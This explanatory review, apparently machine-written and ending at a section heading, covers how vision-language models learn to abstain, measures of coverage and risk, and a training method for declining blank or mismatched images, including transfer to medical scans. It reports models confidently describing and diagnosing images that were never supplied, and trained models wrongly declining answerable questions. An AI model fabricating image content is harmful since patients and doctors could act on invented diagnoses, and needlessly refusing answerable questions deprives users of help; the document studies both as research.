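# Does learned abstention transfer to medical images and other unfamiliar visual tasks?

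## What abstention is and what it would mean for it to transfer

A vision-language model (VLM) takes images and text and produces text. People use VLMs to describe photographs, read signs and receipts, and, mostly in research so far, answer questions about medical scans. A VLM with ordinary training answers almost any question, including those that cannot be answered from the image. Abstention means withholding an answer because the evidence is insufficient or the answer is likely to be wrong. Developers can train a model to abstain, usually on one collection of images, but it is unclear how much of this behaviour remains on other kinds of images.

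Suppose a developer trains a VLM on photographs that blind people took of things around the house, each paired with a question. Some photographs contain the answer. In others, the label faces away from the camera or the room is too dark, and the model learns to decline. A hospital then gives the model a chest radiograph and asks whether the left lung has collapsed. The radiograph may belong to another patient or cut off the top of the lung. Or it may show a collapse that any radiologist would recognize, but the model is close to guessing because it was trained on few radiographs. If abstention transferred, the model would decline in all three cases and still answer the radiograph questions it can handle.

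Models without special training do badly at abstaining. In *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (2026), Ahmed, Miah and colleagues gave an entirely black image to Qwen2.5-VL-7B, an open model with seven billion parameters, and asked where the colon was most prominent. The model placed it in the upper right quadrant. This is an unsupported answer, or mirage, meaning one that treats a missing, blank or wrong image as though it supported the question.

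### Two grounds for abstaining

The radiograph case involves two different reasons to decline. If the file shows the wrong patient, the evidence is missing and even a highly skilled reader couldn't answer. The model may also be guessing when the collapse is visible, in which case the evidence is there but this particular model is likely to be wrong. In *Selective Question Answering under Domain Shift*, Kamath, Jia and Liang (2020) made the same distinction for questions about written passages.

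Missing evidence and likely error are separate problems, because models can guess the answers to many questions from their wording. On the benchmark of Ahmed and colleagues, at least one of five commercial models answered 46% of the questions correctly without the image. A rule based only on the chance of error will let such answers through, even though they are unsupported. It could also let through a radiology report that happens to be right but isn't based on the scan, because the model never received it.

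In experiments, too, a model can learn one of these abilities without the other. Ahmed and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B to decline whenever the image was blank or did not belong to the question. Averaged over four training runs, unsupported answers on blank images fell from 74% to 0.4%. On valid images, the same four models answered only 46% to 53% of the questions correctly and declined about 15%. That leaves roughly a third of the valid questions answered wrongly, though the estimate is rough because different automated judges measured correct answers and refusals. The training did not target those errors, because it bases declining on whether the input supports the question and not on whether the answer is likely to be right.

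Kamath and colleagues found the reverse failure. They took a question-answering model trained on Wikipedia passages and trained a small second model to predict when its answers were wrong. On an even mixture of familiar and unfamiliar questions, all answerable, the combined system could answer 56% at 80% accuracy, compared with 48% using the first model's own probabilities. They then used the same confidence scores to identify questions that a passage does not answer. The system scored 54.0%, only slightly above the 48.9% from giving every question the majority verdict. Adding unanswerable questions to the training data also barely changed how well the system avoided ordinary errors.

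That model was a text model from 2020. *Visual Dependence Does Not Imply Answerability* (2026) reports a partly comparable result for images. In InstructBLIP, a VLM tested with its weights unchanged, confidence separated answerable from unanswerable questions with a score of 54%, where 50% is chance.

### How to measure abstention

The standard framework for abstention is selective prediction, which dates from work on character recognition in the 1950s. *Reliable Visual Question Answering* (Whitehead, Petryk et al., 2022) extended it to questions about images. A selective predictor produces an answer and a confidence score $c$. It shows the answer if $c$ is at least a threshold $\tau$ and otherwise abstains. The score may be the probability the model assigns to its answer, a number the model writes out, or the output of a separate network trained to predict whether the answer is correct.

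Take $N$ questions. Let $n(\tau)$ be the number of answers whose confidence reaches the threshold, and $w(\tau)$ the number of those that are wrong. Coverage is the share of questions the system answers, and selective risk is the error rate among those:

$$C(\tau)=\frac{n(\tau)}{N}, \qquad R(\tau)=\frac{w(\tau)}{n(\tau)}$$

A system that declines everything has zero coverage and, as *Lost in Contrast* (2026) points out, undefined risk, so a risk figure means little without the coverage. A common measure that combines the two is coverage at a fixed risk, $C@r$, which is the largest coverage any threshold can reach while $R(\tau)$ stays at or below $r$.

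An example with ten answers shows how this differs from accuracy. Only the order of the confidence scores changes. Seven answers are always right and three are wrong, so accuracy stays at 70%.

| Order of confidence | Accuracy | AUROC | Coverage at zero risk | Coverage at 20% risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All seven right answers above the three errors | 70% | 100% | 70% | 80% |
| One error at the top, then the seven right answers, then two errors | 70% | 67% | 0% | 80% |
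| The same confidence for all ten | 70% | 50% | 0% | 0% |

If all seven right answers rank above the errors in confidence, a threshold just below the seventh gives seven answers and no mistakes. If one error ranks first instead, any threshold low enough to allow an answer also allows that error, so the system can't answer anything without making a mistake. A user who accepts 20% errors can get eight answers in either case, but a user who tolerates very few errors depends on the few most confident answers being right.

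In real systems too, accuracy alone doesn't determine how many questions a model can answer at a given risk. Whitehead and colleagues compared two models on VQA v2, a large set of questions about everyday photographs. CLIP-ViL was 2.5 percentage points more accurate than ViLBERT, but at 1% risk it could answer only 6.8% of the questions, compared with ViLBERT's 7.5%. Adding a small network that estimated from the image, question and proposed answer whether the answer was correct raised CLIP-ViL's coverage to 15.7% without changing its accuracy. In *Cross-Question Reliable Reinforcement Learning*, Rodriguez and Rohrbach (2026) trained language models to state their confidence on mathematics problems. Two training methods produced the same accuracy, 73.1%, but at 5% risk one model could answer 0.8% of the problems and the other 42.4%.

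The AUROC column in the table measures ranking. For error detection, it is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. The seven right and three wrong answers make 21 pairs. The most confident answer is wrong and ranks above all seven right ones, so 14 of the 21 pairs are ranked correctly. Other experiments, such as the InstructBLIP one, use AUROC to measure how often answerable questions score above unanswerable ones. The two uses correspond to the two grounds for abstaining, and a good score on one doesn't indicate how well a model does on the other.

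Calibration is agreement between stated confidence and the frequency of being right. Expected calibration error (ECE) sorts the answers into bins by confidence, often ten of them, and averages the gap between mean confidence and accuracy in each bin, weighting each bin by its number of answers $n_b$:

$$\mathrm{ECE}=\sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}\,\bigl|\mathrm{acc}_b-\mathrm{conf}_b\bigr|$$

Calibration and ranking are separate properties, although people often use "calibrated" for both. If seven of ten answers are correct, a model that states 70% confidence in each has an ECE of zero, but its scores can't help choose which questions to answer. Conversely, any rescaling that preserves the order of the scores can correct the ECE without changing coverage at any risk level. For this reason, Whitehead and colleagues left out temperature scaling, a popular calibration method that divides a model's raw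 scores by one constant. Temperature scaling can change the order slightly when there are many possible answers.

Some users would rather penalize mistakes than set a limit on risk. For them, Whitehead and colleagues defined effective reliability, which gives one point for a right answer, subtracts $c$ points for a wrong one (here $c$ is a penalty, not a confidence) and gives nothing for abstaining. With a penalty of 1, the ten answers score 0.4 without abstention and 0.7 with perfect abstention. With a penalty of 100, the best system in their comparison scored 8% out of a possible 70%.

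A model that writes "I cannot answer this from the image" is harder to place on these scales because it has only one coverage and one risk, while a confidence score gives a whole curve. *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* (2026) moves the threshold of the confidence-based system until both systems answer the same share of questions, and then compares their error rates. With access to a model's internals, it is also possible to change how often the model abstains. Ahmed and colleagues lowered the score of the word that begins an abstention, which reduced the share of valid questions that one of their models declined from 29% to 10% but led to somewhat more unsupported answers.

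That share is the rate of false abstention, the fraction of questions answerable from the image that the model declines to answer. A test of abstention that leaves it out is easy to pass, because a model can decline every question. In *VisionTrap* (2025), the open model LLaVA flagged 96.7% of unanswerable questions but also labelled almost all the answerable ones unanswerable. *PROGRESSLM* (2026) found a similar pattern in a larger open model, InternVL-3.5-38B, when judging how far along an activity is.

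Prompting alone can shift a model along this trade-off. *From Knowing to Abstaining* (He and Chen, 2026) tested eight open models on questions about natural photographs, half of which were unanswerable. When the prompt simply asked for an answer, the models declined 11.4% of the unanswerable questions and none of the answerable ones. When it asked whether the question was answerable, they rejected 78.0% of the unanswerable questions but also 22.8% of the answerable ones.

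False abstention is a better measure when a model abstains because evidence is missing than when it abstains because it is likely to be wrong. A model that declines a readable radiograph because it would have misread it has acted sensibly, but this still counts as a false abstention. Coverage and risk are fairer measures for a model that abstains when its confidence falls below a threshold.

### What can change between training and use

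Researchers use "distribution shift" for any difference between a model's training data and the data it is later used on. The term covers quite different kinds of change, and abstention may still work under some but fail under others.

The images may look different because they come from another scanner, hospital or camera, while the questions and possible answers stay the same. In *WILDS*, Koh, Sagawa and colleagues (2021) collected ten datasets with natural shifts, several of them of this kind, including tissue slides from five hospitals and wildlife photographs from 323 camera positions. On every dataset, models with standard training did substantially worse on the shifted data. Koh, Sagawa and colleagues also caution that robustness to artificial distortions may not carry over to real shifts. Distortions also differ in how much they reduce accuracy. In *Small Vision-Language Models Know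 When They Are Wrong But Cannot Say So* (2026), blur, glare, compression and two other distortions had little effect on the accuracy of two small VLMs, but severe darkness reduced one model's accuracy from 99% to 22% on four-option questions, where guessing gives 25%.

A second clinic may use the same scanner but see different patients. The images then look alike, but diseases occur at different rates. A confidence score calibrated where a disease is common will tend to overstate the probability of that disease where it is rare.

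New categories are a harder case. Liang, Peng and Sun (2024), in *Selective Classification Under Distribution Shifts*, observe that a classifier with a fixed list of labels must be wrong on every example whose true label is not on the list, so abstaining is the only good outcome. (They call this "label shift", a term most other work reserves for changes in class proportions.) A VLM that writes free text has no such list, but that helps little if no training image linked a disease's name to its appearance. A multiple-choice test also restricts the VLM to a fixed list of answers.

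Finally, the way questions become unanswerable may change, which matters only for abstention. Dataset builders use different methods to create unanswerable questions. *Dr. No* (2026) describes two widely used test sets. UNK-VQA replaces a noun or an attribute in the question, or swaps the scene. MM-UPD removes the right option from a multiple-choice list, supplies options that do not fit the question, or pairs the question with an image it does not fit. He and Chen show why the method matters with another test set, TUBench, which made questions about tables unanswerable by blanking out cells. A simple classifier that saw only the image could tell answerable from unanswerable questions with over 99% accuracy, so a model can learn to spot blank cells without learning to assess evidence.

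Models also notice some gaps more readily than others. *Knowing When Not to Answer* (2026) tested three frontier VLMs and found that they abstained when the image or text was absent, but tried to reconcile evidence that was degraded or contradictory. In *TRAPSBench* (2026), the median of sixteen models detected questions with impossible wording, such as one about the weight of a colour, about four times as readily as questions whose visual information was missing. A model trained on the household photographs in the opening case learns about dark rooms and hidden labels. That may not help it notice a radiograph of the wrong patient, because the image is bright, sharp and of the expected type.

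Other experiments use non-medical perceptual tasks, where the difficulty is mostly in seeing. These tasks include reading text in an image, recognising objects and scenes, and judging ambiguous or misleading pictures. *Seeing Isn't Knowing* (2026) tested the last of these by asking models about spatial relations in views where one object hides another or perspective is misleading. It scored abstention by recall (the share of cases designated for abstention that the model declined) and precision (the share of its declines that fell on those cases), and no model passed 55% on both in either setting. Ambiguity also makes it less clear what counts as an error. On VQA v2, ten people answer each question, and a model earns full credit if at least four of them agree with its answer and partial credit if fewer do, so selective risk there partly measures human disagreement.

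### Three tests of transfer

"Does abstention transfer?" is then too coarse a question, and at least three separate tests stand behind it.

One question is whether the model still ranks its right answers above its wrong ones by confidence on the new images. Accuracy must be reported alongside the ranking result because, with a perfect ranking, coverage at zero risk equals accuracy. A model that gets fewer radiographs right must therefore cover fewer of them at zero risk, even if its ranking is as good as before. Accuracy also can't replace a measure of ranking. *Med-AR* (2026) compared models for chest radiographs. On CheXpert, a public collection, the model that best distinguished disease from its absence was not the one whose confidence best separated its mistakes from its correct answers.

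The next question is whether the old threshold still keeps the risk within its target. Developers choose a threshold on labelled calibration data, and a careful procedure allows for chance in that sample. *Look Again Before You Abstain* (2026) counts the errors among the answers that each threshold accepts, computes an upper confidence limit on the true error rate, and takes the lowest threshold whose limit stays within the target. With small samples, this limit can be far above the observed error rate. If a threshold fixed in advance accepts seven answers and all seven are right, the 95% upper limit is still about 35%. The guarantee holds only if the new cases are exchangeable with the calibration cases, which in practice means that they come from the same source. Within VQA v2, Whitehead and colleagues found that thresholds carried over with small differences in risk.

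A threshold set on one source of data may not give the same error rate on another. In the text experiments of Kamath and colleagues, answers with a stated probability of 60% were right about 80% of the time on familiar passages and 45% on unfamiliar ones, so the same threshold gave very different error rates. *Explicit Abstention Knobs for Predictable Reliability in Video Question Answering* (2026) reports a related problem in video, where confidence controlled risk well on familiar material but fell too little when the evidence was degraded. This kind of failure is less serious than a bad ranking of answers by confidence, which no threshold can fix. If the ranking is intact, a few labelled images from a new hospital may be enough to set a new threshold.

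The remaining test is whether false abstention stays low. A model could meet any risk target on radiographs by declining all of them, and some training pushes models in that direction. As Ahmed and colleagues progressively blurred valid images, the share that one of their trained models declined rose from 22% to 75%. Part of that rise is appropriate, since heavy blur destroys evidence. But unfamiliarity alone is a poor reason to decline. Kamath and colleagues' model still answered 40% to 50% of the questions correctly in most of the unfamiliar datasets, and a rule that declined everything unfamiliar would have discarded those correct answers along with the errors.

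## Training a model to decline a missing or wrong image

Abstention is easier to train when the evidence is missing, because a developer can create such cases at will by removing a question's photograph or swapping in a different one. Ahmed and colleagues built their training method, TIDE (Training with Informative-Divergence Evidence), on this idea to target a failure that Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues described in *Mirage* (2026).

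### Answers about images that are not there

Asadi and colleagues wrote 200 questions about images, in 20 categories ranging from brain scans to licence plates, and sent them to leading models of late 2025 without any image. The models, including GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, described visual details with no sign of doubt more than 60% of the time on average. When asked what tissue a missing slide showed, GPT-5 answered kidney and Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered heart muscle. When the prompt included a common instruction to base statements on the visual evidence, the problem got worse, and most models described a non-existent image 90% to 100% of the time.

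Gemini 3 Pro invented diseases more often than normal findings when the researchers asked it to diagnose a medical image that was missing. They told the model that one image was attached and asked for a diagnosis 200 times for each of five kinds of medical image. "Normal" was among the most frequent single answers, but the diseases included melanoma and a severe type of heart attack. If an upload fails, a doctor or patient could receive such a diagnosis with no sign that the model had no image.

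Accuracy scores don't expose the problem, because models often reach the right answer from an image they invented. On six public benchmarks, four frontier models kept on average 70% to 80% of their accuracy when the images were removed, with medical benchmarks at the upper end. Some of this is luck, since one of the medical benchmarks consists of yes/no questions, and guessing gets about half of those right. But on MicroVQA, a set of five-option questions about microscope images, GPT-5.1 scored 62% with the images and 44% without them, still well above the 20% expected from chance.

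Asadi and colleagues also found that for 74% to 77% of the questions on three benchmarks, at least one of three models answered correctly without the image. This is weaker evidence than it appears, because three models guessing independently on five-option questions would reach 49%. Stronger evidence came from a small language model with no visual input. After training on 100,000 chest radiograph questions from ReXVQA, with the images removed, it outscored the frontier VLMs and the average radiologist on the held-out test. Many of the answers can evidently be inferred from the wording of the questions.

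Removing the image exposes a model that guesses answers from the question's wording. When the right image is present, a guess looks the same as an answer read from the image, so *Mirage Probes* (2026) labels guesses indirectly, by comparing what a model writes with and without the image. TIDE addresses the visible cases, where the image is blank or wrong and the model should decline.

### Why ordinary training allows it

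Ahmed and colleagues trace the failure to the loss that ordinary training minimises. A VLM learns to give a high probability to the reference answer $A$, given a question $Q$ and an image $V$. The lowest average loss it can reach is the conditional entropy $H(A\mid Q,V)$, which is the uncertainty about the answer that remains when both are known. A model that ignores the image can get down to $H(A\mid Q)$. The difference between them is the conditional mutual information, or how much the image reveals about the answer to someone who already knows the question:

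$$H(A\mid Q)-H(A\mid Q,V)=I(A;V\mid Q)$$

When the image always settles a yes/no question, ignoring it adds one bit of loss per question if the wording gives no hint of the answer. The added loss falls to 0.47 bits if the wording alone predicts the answer 90% of the time, and to 0.08 bits at 99%. So the more predictable the answers are from the wording, the less training rewards a model for using the image.

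The other half of the argument holds even if the answers are unpredictable. Ordinary training data pair every question with its own image, so the loss has no term for a blank or unrelated one. A model can respond to such an input in any way without penalty. Ahmed and colleagues suppose that it averages over the images that usually accompany the question:

$$p(a\mid q,\varnothing)=\int p(a\mid q,v)\,\hat p(v\mid q)\,dv$$

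Here $\varnothing$ is the missing image and $\hat p(v\mid q)$ is the distribution of images the model would expect with question $q$. People tend to collect images that show something noteworthy, which would explain the lean towards disease. However, the averaging is assumed rather than derived from the loss.

The evidence for the first half of the argument is mixed. Seeing the image raised the accuracy of five models, three commercial and two open, by an average of 77 percentage points on questions about scanned documents, but by only one point on MedXpertQA, a set of expert-level medical questions. The models tended to answer without an image more often where the image helped less (a correlation of −0.41 across models and domains), which is consistent with the argument. But the document questions are open-ended and the MedXpertQA ones are multiple choice. The correlation is −0.07 among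 multiple-choice questions and −0.05 among open-ended ones, so the question format may account for most of the overall correlation.

For abstention the second half matters more. Even a model that read every image perfectly would have no trained response to a blank one.

### The two stages of TIDE

The first stage teaches the model to match questions with images. It changes only the projector, the component that converts the output of the image encoder into a form the language model can use. Each question comes with five candidates, namely its own image, a wrong image from the same domain, a wrong image from another domain and the images of two other questions. (Some questions have several images, which stay together.) Training computes the cosine similarity $s_k$ between the question and each candidate, where $s_0$ belongs to the right image, and minimises

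$$\mathcal L_1=-\log\frac{e^{s_0/0.2}}{\sum_{k=0}^{4}e^{s_k/0.2}}$$

The loss is low when the right image matches the question much better than the other four do. This stage never uses the answer to the question.

Ahmed and colleagues prove a theorem about a contrast of this form, but with a different score. Their "evidence advantage" is the amount by which an image raises the log-probability of the right answer $a$ compared with a blank:

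$$E(v)=\log\frac{p(a\mid q,v)}{p(a\mid q,\varnothing)}$$

A model that ignores images gives all five candidates the same score, so it can't do better than picking one at random, which gives a loss of $\log 5$. Such a model therefore can't minimise the ordinary loss and this contrast together if the images carry any information about the answers.

The theorem gives little support to the method that worked, because the main experiments used cosine similarity, which the proof doesn't cover. When the researchers trained a model on the evidence advantage itself in a preliminary study, unsupported answers fell only from 76% to 72%. This contrast also leaves the response to a blank image untrained, because the blank-image term is the same for all five candidates and cancels out of the loss.

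The second stage trains the response directly. The training set contains 3,000 questions, each paired in turn with its valid image, a black image, a wrong image from the same domain and a wrong image from another domain. For the valid image, the target response is the reference answer. For the black image, it is a statement that the image is blank. For either wrong image, it is a statement that the image doesn't show what the question asks about. The four versions count equally. Training adjusts low-rank adapters, which are small sets of weights added to the language model, and leaves the original weights unchanged.

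Nearly all of the benefit comes from the second stage. In one comparison on Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the second stage alone reduced unsupported answers to 6.1%. Using both stages reduced them to 6.0%, but the two-stage model declined more valid questions. Running the stages in reverse order removed most of the learned behaviour on that model, because retraining the projector changed the inputs the adapters had learned to respond to. On some other models, the reverse order did slightly better.

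### Results on the domains used in training

The questions came from ten public sets. Five are medical or biological: two of chest radiographs (ReXVQA and part of VQA-RAD), one of pathology images (PathVQA), MicroVQA and MedXpertQA. The others cover scanned documents, infographics, text in photographs, university-level problems and frames from educational videos. The test used 1,000 further questions, each in the same four versions, and none of their images or wordings appeared in training. Ahmed and colleagues trained ten open models of 7 to 12 billion parameters with the same recipe. They repeated the training on three of them with different random seeds, for a total of 15 trained models.

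Training reduced the rate of unsupported answers on blank and wrong images for every model, from a range of 45.0–88.2% to 2.9–18.1%. The researchers had already looked at 712 of the test questions, or at closely related material, during earlier development. On the remaining 288, the rates fell from 39.6–86.3% to 2.0–12.0%, so prior inspection doesn't explain the result. Larger versions of Qwen2.5-VL had lower rates before training but still improved, with the 72-billion-parameter version falling from 28.1% to 10.1%.

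Blank images account for much of the improvement. Averaged over four seeds of Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the rate of unsupported answers fell to nearly zero on blank images, from 23.7% to 3.5% on wrong images from another domain, and only from 37.5% to 24.4% on wrong images from the same domain. All 15 trained models had the most trouble with same-domain images. In a hospital, the equivalent would be a radiograph that belongs to another patient.

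These rates depend on an automated judge, GPT-5.5, which read each response along with a caption of the image the model had received. Two people, with a third to settle disagreements, labelled 420 responses without knowing the judge's verdicts. The judge agreed moderately with the final human labels, with a kappa of 0.63 (0 is chance and 1 is perfect). It flagged 96% of the answers that people considered unsupported, but people agreed with only 60% of its flags, so the published rates are probably too high. Under the human labels, the rate was 39% for the untrained Qwen model and 12% for the model trained in both stages, compared with 45% and 14% under the judge's labels, so the improvement is about as large.

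The human labels cast doubt on a secondary finding, based on the judge's labels, that the first stage alone made the problem much worse. After that stage, the model gave unsupported answers on 70% of the invalid images by the judge's count but 35% by the human count, which is slightly below the untrained model. Much of the gap may come from garbled output, which people labelled separately but the judge could count as unsupported answers.

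### Which training examples mattered

Ahmed and colleagues retrained the second stage on Qwen2.5-VL-7B with different sets of examples to find out which ones the model learns from, and tested it on 500 separate questions. The first three columns give the rate of unsupported answers for each kind of invalid image.

| Training examples | Blank | Wrong, same domain | Wrong, other domain | All invalid images | False abstention |
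|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 72.4% | 37.2% | 24.6% | 44.7% | 1.6% |
| Valid images only | 100% | 93.6% | 95.6% | 96.4% | 0% |
| Valid and blank | 0% | 91.6% | 91.6% | 61.1% | 0% |
| Valid and same-domain wrong | 62.4% | 25.4% | 5.0% | 30.9% | 10.8% |
| Valid and other-domain wrong | 67.8% | 47.8% | 7.8% | 41.1% | 2.8% |
| All four versions | 0% | 17.0% | 1.4% | 6.1% | 22.2% |
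| Generic refusals, valid images only | 91.2% | 72.0% | 68.8% | 77.3% | 0.4% |

Fine-tuning on valid images alone more than doubled the rate of unsupported answers, to 96.4%. This fits the second half of the theory, since more training on answering removed whatever tendency to decline the released model had. Anyone who adapts a VLM to a new domain using only answerable questions risks the same effect.

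Abstention transferred unevenly from one kind of invalid image to another. A model trained on blank images declined every blank image in the test but answered 91.6% of the questions paired with wrong images. It seems to have learned to recognise black images but not to compare an image with the question. A model trained on wrong images from the same domain did better on wrong images from other domains than a model trained on those directly. Neither of these two models handled blank images well.

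The last row tests whether training on generic refusals, without any invalid images, teaches a model to decline invalid images. The training set paired valid images with questions that no still image can answer, such as when someone took the picture or what will happen next. The target response was the same sentence that the other models learned for wrong images. The resulting model declined few invalid images, so in this experiment the training set had to include invalid images for a model to learn to decline them. When the model did decline, it was responding mostly to the wording of the question. It declined more than half of the invalid inputs in the document and scene-text domains, where the questions resembled the training templates, but at most 5% in the other domains.

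The wrong images didn't need to be difficult. When the researchers replaced both structured kinds with images drawn at random from the training set, 85% of which came from another domain, the rate for same-domain wrong images was 16.2%, about the same as before. Accuracy on valid images fell by 3.4 percentage points. Developers could build such training data by shuffling the images they already have. Both this result and the failure of generic refusals recurred on two further seeds, but the researchers ran most ablations on a single model.

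### Domains left out of training

To test transfer, Ahmed and colleagues removed one domain at a time from training, both as valid images and as wrong ones. For each of the ten domains, they retrained Qwen2.5-VL-7B with three seeds and tested each resulting model on the excluded domain. They retrained only the second stage, because they could not exclude a domain from the first.

Averaged over the ten domains, the models gave unsupported answers on 9.0% of the invalid images from the domain left out of training. The rate was 8.5% for models trained on all ten domains in both stages, and 45.0% for the untrained model on the full test. All 30 runs beat the untrained model, and in 29 of them the improvement was larger than sampling error in the test questions would explain. Abstention on blank and mismatched images therefore seems to transfer to a new domain with almost no loss.

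The missing domains were still partly familiar to the models. A model trained without ReXVQA still trained on the chest radiographs in VQA-RAD, and one trained without VQA-RAD still trained on those in ReXVQA. Half of the ten sets are medical or biological, so every model trained on several of them. None of the runs tested how a model that learned to abstain only on household photographs would handle radiographs.

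The two chest radiograph sets still had the highest rates of unsupported answers when they were left out of training. Models trained on all ten domains show the same weakness. The next table gives rates for one such model, trained with the second stage alone, over all three kinds of invalid image. These rates come from a simpler judge that read only the response. It counts some correct descriptions of a wrong image as unsupported, which inflates the figures for the untrained model. The last column gives the average similarity between the right image and its same-domain replacement, measured by DINOv2, a separate vision model.

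| Question set | Untrained model | Trained model | Image similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReXVQA (chest radiographs) | 72.7% | 24.7% | 0.91 |
| VQA-RAD (chest radiographs) | 58.7% | 12.7% | 0.63 |
| PathVQA (pathology) | 72.0% | 8.7% | 0.23 |
| MicroVQA (microscopy) | 94.0% | 7.3% | 0.46 |
| MedXpertQA (medical expert questions) | 82.7% | 0.7% | 0.17 |
| DocVQA (scanned documents) | 64.0% | 1.3% | 0.49 |
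| TextVQA (text in photographs) | 73.3% | 1.3% | 0.04 |

Chest radiographs show the same anatomy from much the same angle, so a wrong one looks a lot like the right one. Across all ten domains, when the wrong image came from the same domain, the trained model answered 6% of questions in the third where it was least similar to the right image and 36% in the third where it was most similar. Within single domains the difference was much smaller, 15% against 20%, and could be due to chance. Similarity alone also can't explain why the model did so well on documents, which resemble one another about as much as the microscope images do.

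The type of question probably matters too. A question about a document often asks for a name or number that only one page contains, whereas almost any chest radiograph shows whether the heart is enlarged. If the file holds another patient's radiograph, nothing in the image or the question reveals the mistake, and a hospital would have to catch it from the patient's records. Ahmed and colleagues checked their 3,000 same-domain training pairs for wrong images that still showed what the question asked about, and found only two plausible cases. But their human annotators disagreed about 46 of 140 responses to same-domain wrong images, compared with 13 of 140 for blank images.

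The 9.0% figure also leaves out false abstention, so it covers only one side of the transfer question. The preliminary study gives false abstention by domain, but for a model trained on all ten domains. That model declined 49% of the valid questions in PathVQA, 33% in ReXVQA and 15% in VQA-RAD, but no more than 10% in any other set. Each set had only 39 valid questions, so these figures are rough. Domains where the model gave more unsupported answers when shown a wrong image from the same domain also tended to have more false abstention (rank correlation 0.82). The model was worse at telling valid questions from invalid ones on radiographs and pathology images, and making it more or less willing to decline would only trade one error for the other.

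### The cost on valid images

The same training recipe can produce models that decline questions at very different rates, depending on the random seed. Across four seeds, Qwen2.5-VL-7B declined between 3.5% and 25.0% of valid questions, compared with 2.6% before training. The seeds with the fewest unsupported answers declined the most valid questions. This trade-off was worst for InternVL3-8B. Its second seed reduced unsupported answers to 2.9%, compared with 13.5% for the first, but declined 44.3% of valid questions, compared with 6.2% for the first. That seed's accuracy was 35.9%, down from 52.9% before training.

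Accuracy doesn't always reveal false abstention. In the ablation experiments, the model trained on all four versions declined 22.2% of valid questions but still scored 51.8%, slightly above the untrained model's 49.0%. Fine-tuning on valid images alone raised accuracy to 56.2%, so training on answering had improved the score, and false abstention removed only part of that gain.

Much of the variation between seeds is in how readily the model declines, which a developer can adjust after training. Two of the Qwen seeds differed by 8.1 percentage points in unsupported answers. When Ahmed and colleagues shifted the score of the word that begins an abstention so that both models declined equally often, the difference fell to at most 2.7 points. This adjustment requires valid questions from the domain where the model will be used, and a setting chosen on photographs may be wrong for pathology.

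Blurring the images raises abstention, much as a more cautious seed does. The model trained with only the second stage declined 75% of questions about blurred images, the steep rise described earlier. In the model trained with both stages, blur raised the share of declined questions from 29% to 63%. Neither model was trained on blurred images, so learned abstention does transfer to a new kind of bad input. However, the test doesn't separate images that had become unreadable from those a person could still read, so we can't tell how much of the extra abstention was justified.

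A developer could avoid retraining by putting a filter in front of the unmodified model. SigLIP, a model that scores how well an image matches a text, works well as the filter. On Qwen2.5-VL-7B, it allowed unsupported answers 6.0% of the time and rejected 25.8% of valid questions. A TIDE model had about the same results, at 6.0% and 29.2%, but answered more valid questions correctly (45% compared with 38%). On other models, training usually did better than the filter. At equal rates of false abstention, training gave clearly fewer unsupported answers in 9 of 13 comparisons, and the filter gave clearly fewer in one. Instructing the untrained Qwen model to abstain when necessary reduced unsupported answers to 7.0%, but the model also declined 38.0% of valid questions.

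### The same kinds of invalid image

The leave-one-domain-out test changes the subject of the images but not the way they are made invalid. In the domains left out of training, the model still receives a black rectangle or an image that belongs to another question, and it trained on both. The test therefore doesn't cover other reasons a question can be unanswerable. Separate experiments are needed for cases such as an image with the relevant part cropped off, a label turned away from the camera or a question with a false premise.

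Ahmed and colleagues also tested the two-stage model on MMStar, a general benchmark of questions about images. This test was slightly further from the training conditions, because the model hadn't been trained on MMStar and they used a different procedure to choose the wrong images. Unsupported answers fell from 38.0% to 5.2%, and accuracy was 56.7%, compared with 56.3% before. The invalid images were still blanks and swaps, so the result mainly shows that the model hadn't just learned quirks in how one benchmark was built.

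HallusionBench tests whether a model misreads images that match the question, including visual illusions and altered figures. The trained model scored 56.7% and the untrained one 56.2%, a difference well within sampling error. Learning to decline blank and mismatched images did not measurably reduce the model's mistakes about valid ones.

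## When the reason a question cannot be answered changes

A question about an image can be unanswerable for reasons other than a blank or swapped image. A photograph may show the right street from too far away to read a sign, or a multiple-choice question may leave out the correct answer. A model that learned to decline in one of these cases may not decline in another, even when the subject of the image stays the same. Several benchmarks can test this, but what a good score means depends on how their builders created the unanswerable questions.

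### How benchmarks make questions unanswerable

Some unanswerable questions occur naturally. In VizWiz, a collection of photographs and questions from blind people, many pictures happen not to show what the person asked about. Most other benchmarks alter answerable questions so that they cannot be answered. UNK-VQA changes questions and scenes, and masks or copies objects in everyday photographs. MM-UPD alters the options or the image of multiple-choice questions. TUBench covers computer code, geometry problems, tables and general visual questions. MM-AQA, the benchmark in *Knowing When Not to Answer*, alters exam questions and long documents in 22 ways, such as by cropping a diagram, hiding a page or adding a caption that contradicts the text.

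An edit can leave traces, like the blank cells in TUBench's unanswerable tables. He and Chen measured how well such traces predict whether a question is answerable. They gave Qwen2.5-VL-7B the question and any answer options without the image, and recorded its hidden state (the vector of internal activations) just before it would have begun to reply. They then trained a probe, a small neural network, to predict from it whether the question was answerable. A second probe received only the image. If judging answerability requires comparing the image with the question, neither probe should do better than chance.

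| Question set | Always the commonest verdict | Text alone | Image alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| UNK-VQA | 54% | 54.0% | 52.6% |
| MM-UPD, right option missing | 57% | 99.8% | 57.4% |
| MM-UPD, options don't fit the question | 50% | 98.1% | 50.0% |
| MM-UPD, image doesn't fit the question | 50% | 50.0% | 74.7% |
| TUBench, code | 55% | 57.3% | 61.9% |
| TUBench, geometry | 50% | 77.2% | 50.0% |
| TUBench, tables | 50% | 50.0% | 99.7% |
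| TUBench, general visual questions | 50% | 77.9% | 50.1% |

Across MM-UPD, text alone predicts answerability with 90% accuracy. A high text score is legitimate when the options don't fit the question, because anyone can see that problem without the image. The near-perfect score for missing options is more suspicious, because a reader normally needs the image to know which option is right. He and Chen attribute that score to the way the benchmark's builders removed options and to the builders' standard wording. For mismatched images, the image alone is enough to predict the label in three cases out of four, because the replacement pictures came from different sources.

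A model trained on a dataset with such a shortcut can learn to recognize how the unanswerable questions were constructed instead of what makes a question unanswerable, and a model that learned the same shortcut elsewhere can score well on that dataset. These probes found no shortcut in UNK-VQA, so it is the cleanest of the three benchmarks for testing transfer.

### Detail that the photograph lacks

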